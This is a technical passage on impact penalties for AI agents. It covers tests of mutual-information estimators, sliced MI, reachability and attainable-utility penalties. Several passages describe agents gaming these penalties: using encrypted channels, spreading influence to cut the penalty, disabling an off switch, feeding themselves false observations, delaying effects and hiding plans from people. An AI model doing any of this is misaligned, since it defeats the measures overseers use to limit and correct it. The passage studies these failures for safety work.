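A pretrained network can reduce the data needed to estimate mutual information. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested estimates on pairs of noisy photographs that shared only their category. When they trained the whole network from scratch, the estimate was still rising at about 100,000 samples, but it settled quickly when they used a fixed, pretrained image network. However, that network had already learned to recognize those categories, and a designer has no such network for side effects nobody has anticipated.

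### Planting influence of known size

A designer can test an estimator on the agent's own data by adding some influence of known size and measuring how much of it the estimator finds. The true MI of the original data can remain unknown. The test has four steps:

1. Record the policy in new episodes that neither the agent nor the critic has trained on.
2. For each recording, draw a random code $Z$ and add it to the record of the action. Add a noisy copy of the code, $W$, to the record of the outcome.
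3. Train new critics from scratch on the original recordings and on the altered ones. Some should have a different design from the critic used in training.
4. Compare the estimates on separate, held-out recordings.

The code and its noise are independent of everything else, so the true MI rises by exactly $I(Z;W)$. The share of the planted influence that the estimator misses is

$$m = 1-\frac{\hat I_{\text{after}}-\hat I_{\text{before}}}{I(Z;W)}.$$

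Suppose the original estimate is 5 nats, the designer plants another 5, and the critic uses InfoNCE with $K = 512$. The second estimate can't exceed 6.24 nats, so the test shows that the estimator misses at least 75% of the planted influence.

A code in its own column would be too easy to find, so the designer can blend it into the rest of the record with an invertible transformation, which leaves the MI unchanged. Some planted effects should be plain copies, and others should be rare, split into many weak ones, or visible only in combinations of variables. The designer should report the worst result for each form, because an average could hide a form that the critic misses completely. A test with nothing planted will show how much the estimates vary by chance.

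Abdelaleem and colleagues ran a simpler test of this sort with images. They paired a rotated and resized image of a digit with a different, noisy image of the same digit, so the two images shared only the digit's label, which carries 2.30 nats of information. From 16,384 pairs, their method estimated $2.17\pm0.08$ nats, about 6% too low.

If critics detect all of 100 planted effects of one form, the designer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 3% of effects like those. This provides little evidence that they would detect forms of influence that nobody planted. Critics will almost certainly miss an encrypted code, so the designer must either give them the keys or keep the agent away from encryption.

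To test whether the estimate stays accurate when an agent is trained against it, the designer has to let the agent use the planted influence. For example, the agent could earn reward by sending a signal through any of three artificial channels: one plain, one rarely available and one encrypted. The designer can calculate the true MI of each channel because they built it. If the agent switches to the encrypted channel after training under the penalty, and the estimate falls while the true MI does not, the agent has learned to exploit the estimator.

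### Measures other than mutual information

If the estimate of MI fails these tests, the designer could penalize something easier to estimate. The table compares four alternatives with MI.

| Measure | What the designer supplies | What has to be estimated | Penalizes an agent that always breaks the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | Nothing about outcomes | How actions change the probabilities of outcomes | No |
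| Wasserstein dependency | A distance between outcomes | The best critic with a limited slope | No |
| Sliced MI | A numerical description of outcomes | MI between many pairs of single numbers | No |
| Relative reachability | A baseline and a set of states | Which states the agent can still reach | Yes |
| Attainable utility preservation | A baseline and a set of goals | How well the agent could pursue each goal | Yes |

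### Wasserstein dependency

MI compares real action–outcome pairs with shuffled ones using KL divergence, which ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Ozair and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. They calculate it from a critic:

$$I_W = \sup_{f}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p(a,s')}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{p(a)p(s')}[f]\Big).$$

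The critic's scores for two pairs must differ by no more than the distance between the pairs. The formula has no exponential, so a few shuffled pairs with very large scores can't dominate the average.

Rare events also distort the estimate less. If no two pairs are farther apart than $D$, changing a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution changes $I_W$ by at most $3\varepsilon D$. The same change can increase MI by an unlimited amount.

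A penalty based on distance can also reflect the stakes, but only if the designer chooses the distance carefully. Suppose outcomes are measured by how many lamps or houses lose power, and pressing a button is a distance of 1 from not pressing it. If the agent presses the button half the time, $I_W$ is 0.5 whether the button controls a million houses or a single lamp. For the houses, the shortest way to turn real pairs into shuffled ones is to change the action, at a distance of 1, and keep the outcome the same. If the designer forbids changes to the action, $I_W$ becomes 500,000 for the houses and stays at 0.5 for the lamp.

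Once those changes are forbidden, the critic may give completely different scores to almost identical messages. A sample then again can't reveal the dependence if a table filled in by coin tosses determines each message's effect. If the distance between similar messages is small, $I_W$ itself is close to zero for that table, so the agent's control is negligible by that measure.

Any critic that respects the limit on its slope gives, on average, a lower bound on $I_W$, so, as before, a small penalty doesn't guarantee that $I_W$ is small. Ozair and colleagues enforced the slope limit only approximately, and a critic that exceeds it by a factor of two can double the estimate.

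Ozair and colleagues tested a hybrid, InfoNCE with a limited slope, by measuring how well the trained networks represented images. Each pair of images contained letters from several alphabets, and the second image showed the next letter of each. With 50,000 training pairs, ordinary InfoNCE did almost perfectly on one or two letters but much worse on three, which allowed 137,280 combinations. The hybrid's performance declined more gradually. This suggests that limiting the slope helps when MI is high, but they didn't test whether the estimate was accurate or try to minimize it.

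### Sliced mutual information

Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, avoid high dimensions by projecting both variables onto random directions. Each projection gives a pair of single numbers, whose MI is easier to estimate, and the measure is the average over all directions:

$$\mathrm{SI}(A;S') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\varphi}\big[I(\theta^\top A;\,\varphi^\top S')\big].$$

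Sliced MI is zero only when the action and outcome are independent. Under suitable conditions, its estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples and of the number of projection directions, apart from logarithmic factors. These properties make it attractive for checking whether any dependence remains. Training with random slices also did well at removing information from representations.

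As a measure of how much influence an agent has, it works badly. Sliced MI never exceeds the MI, and Goldfeld and Greenewald warn against treating it as a proxy because the gap can be unlimited. Semenenko and colleagues derived its exact value for independent Gaussian pairs, and their formula gives the following for the 20 crates:

| Correlation | MI | Sliced MI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16.6 | 0.0215 |
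| 0.99 | 39.2 | 0.0264 |
| Approaching 1 | No limit | 0.0270 |

Most random directions mix all the crates, so the projected action and the projected outcome share little mutual information. Such small values are also hard to measure. At a correlation of 0.9, Goldfeld and Greenewald's bound on the error from using 1,000 random directions is 0.013 nats, more than half the value being measured.

Semenenko and colleagues also found that sliced MI is biased towards redundancy, meaning the same information repeated in many places. They sent five numbers through a noisy channel in two ways. When the numbers were nearly copies of one another, the MI was 3.04 nats and the sliced MI was 1.82. After a transformation made them uncorrelated, the MI rose to 7.48 but the sliced MI fell to 0.17. By controlling several things separately, an agent could therefore more than double its influence while reducing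 its penalty by over 90%. The same bias makes sliced MI relatively sensitive to a blackout, since all the houses lose power together.

*InfoAtlas* (2026) describes two related failures of sliced MI. Different kinds of dependence can have the same sliced MI, and projection can make a complicated nonlinear dependence hard to detect. Choosing the most informative directions helps only partly. For the crates, the best single pair of directions gives 0.83 nats, which is the MI for one crate and leaves out the other 19.

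### Relative reachability

Relative reachability measures lost options, so it can penalize an agent that breaks the vase every time. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 for impossible to 1. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

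Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. In the paper's grid worlds, this penalty stopped the agent from pushing a box into a corner. With a suitable baseline, it also stopped the agent from taking sushi from a customer and from putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

The penalty grows with the amount of damage, but each further breakage adds less. Suppose a room has 20 vases that the agent can break but not repair, and $R$ is 1 for every state it can reach. Breaking the first vase makes half of all states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. The second adds 0.25 and the tenth adds 0.001. The penalty would be the same if the vases were power stations, unless the designer gave the states different weights.

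The number of states is also the main obstacle to estimating reachability. Twenty vases have about a million possible states and a trillion pairs of states. The paper says the exact measure is impractical beyond grid worlds. Its algorithm initially treats every state as unreachable from every other, and updates this as the agent explores. The agent therefore incurs no penalty for destroying an option it hasn't yet discovered.

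Krakovna and colleagues tested how much such errors matter. Their method rewards an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. In a deterministic world, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. They compared exact calculations with a neural network's approximation. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode.

| Environment | No penalty | Exact | Neural network |
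|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The network prevented most side effects, but it did worse in the larger environments, where an approximation is most needed.

Even an exactly calculated penalty can fail because of its baseline. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent has to open a door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the baseline is doing nothing for a single step, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to go back and close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend a baseline that starts at the beginning of the episode,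 although this can bring back the incentive to undo a rescue.

A designer can check some of these estimates by experiment. If any policy gets the agent from its current state to state $s$, then $s$ is still reachable, however the environment works. Suppose the designer picks 1,000 goals at random from a chosen set, restarts a simulator from the current state for each one, and the agent fails to reach 5% of them. If $R$ is the probability of ever reaching a goal, the designer can be 99% confident that the agent has lost at most about 10% of the goals in that set. The true loss could be smaller, since some failures may only reflect poor training. A safety limit needs an upper bound like this, which sampling can't generally provide for MI.

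### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. If $V_r(s)$ is the most reward that the agent could earn from state $s$ by pursuing goal $r$, the penalty is the average change over a set of goals $\mathcal R$:

$$d_{AU} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|V_r(s'_t)-V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

A penalty that counts gains as well as losses penalizes an agent for acquiring resources or new abilities, even if the agent breaks nothing. The stepwise relative reachability paper shows why this can matter in an environment where the agent could disable its own off switch. With doing nothing as the baseline, the agent disabled the switch when penalized only for losses, but not when penalized for both gains and losses.

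The designer doesn't have to list every state or define a distance between states. *Towards a New Impact Measure* conjectures that for advanced agents, even a random set of goals might work, because power helps with almost any goal. For simpler agents, the goals have to relate to what the designer wants to protect. If none of the goals depends on the neighbours' electricity, the agent may receive no penalty for cutting it off.

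Random errors in the estimated values push this penalty upwards. If each value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, an action that changes nothing still has an average penalty of 0.11. Averaging over more goals doesn't remove this error, because absolute differences are never negative and so cannot cancel out. The agent would probably become too cautious, which is safer than the underestimates common with MI.

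*Towards a New Impact Measure* also lists ways to lower the penalty without lowering the agent's impact. The agent could build a device that feeds it false observations, so that its other goals seem as attainable as before. It could delay its effects until the measurement period is over, or hide its plans so that people don't react to them. These tactics would work even if every $V_r$ were exact. The post proposes penalizing any action that doesn't help with the agent's main goal, but it doesn't prove that this would prevent all such tactics.

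Including gains in ability also makes the penalty harder to check. A successful trial shows that the agent can still do something, which puts a limit on how much ability it can have lost. But a failed trial doesn't rule out a gain, because a better strategy might have succeeded. To certify that an agent has not become more powerful, a designer would again need an upper bound that can't be obtained from samples alone.
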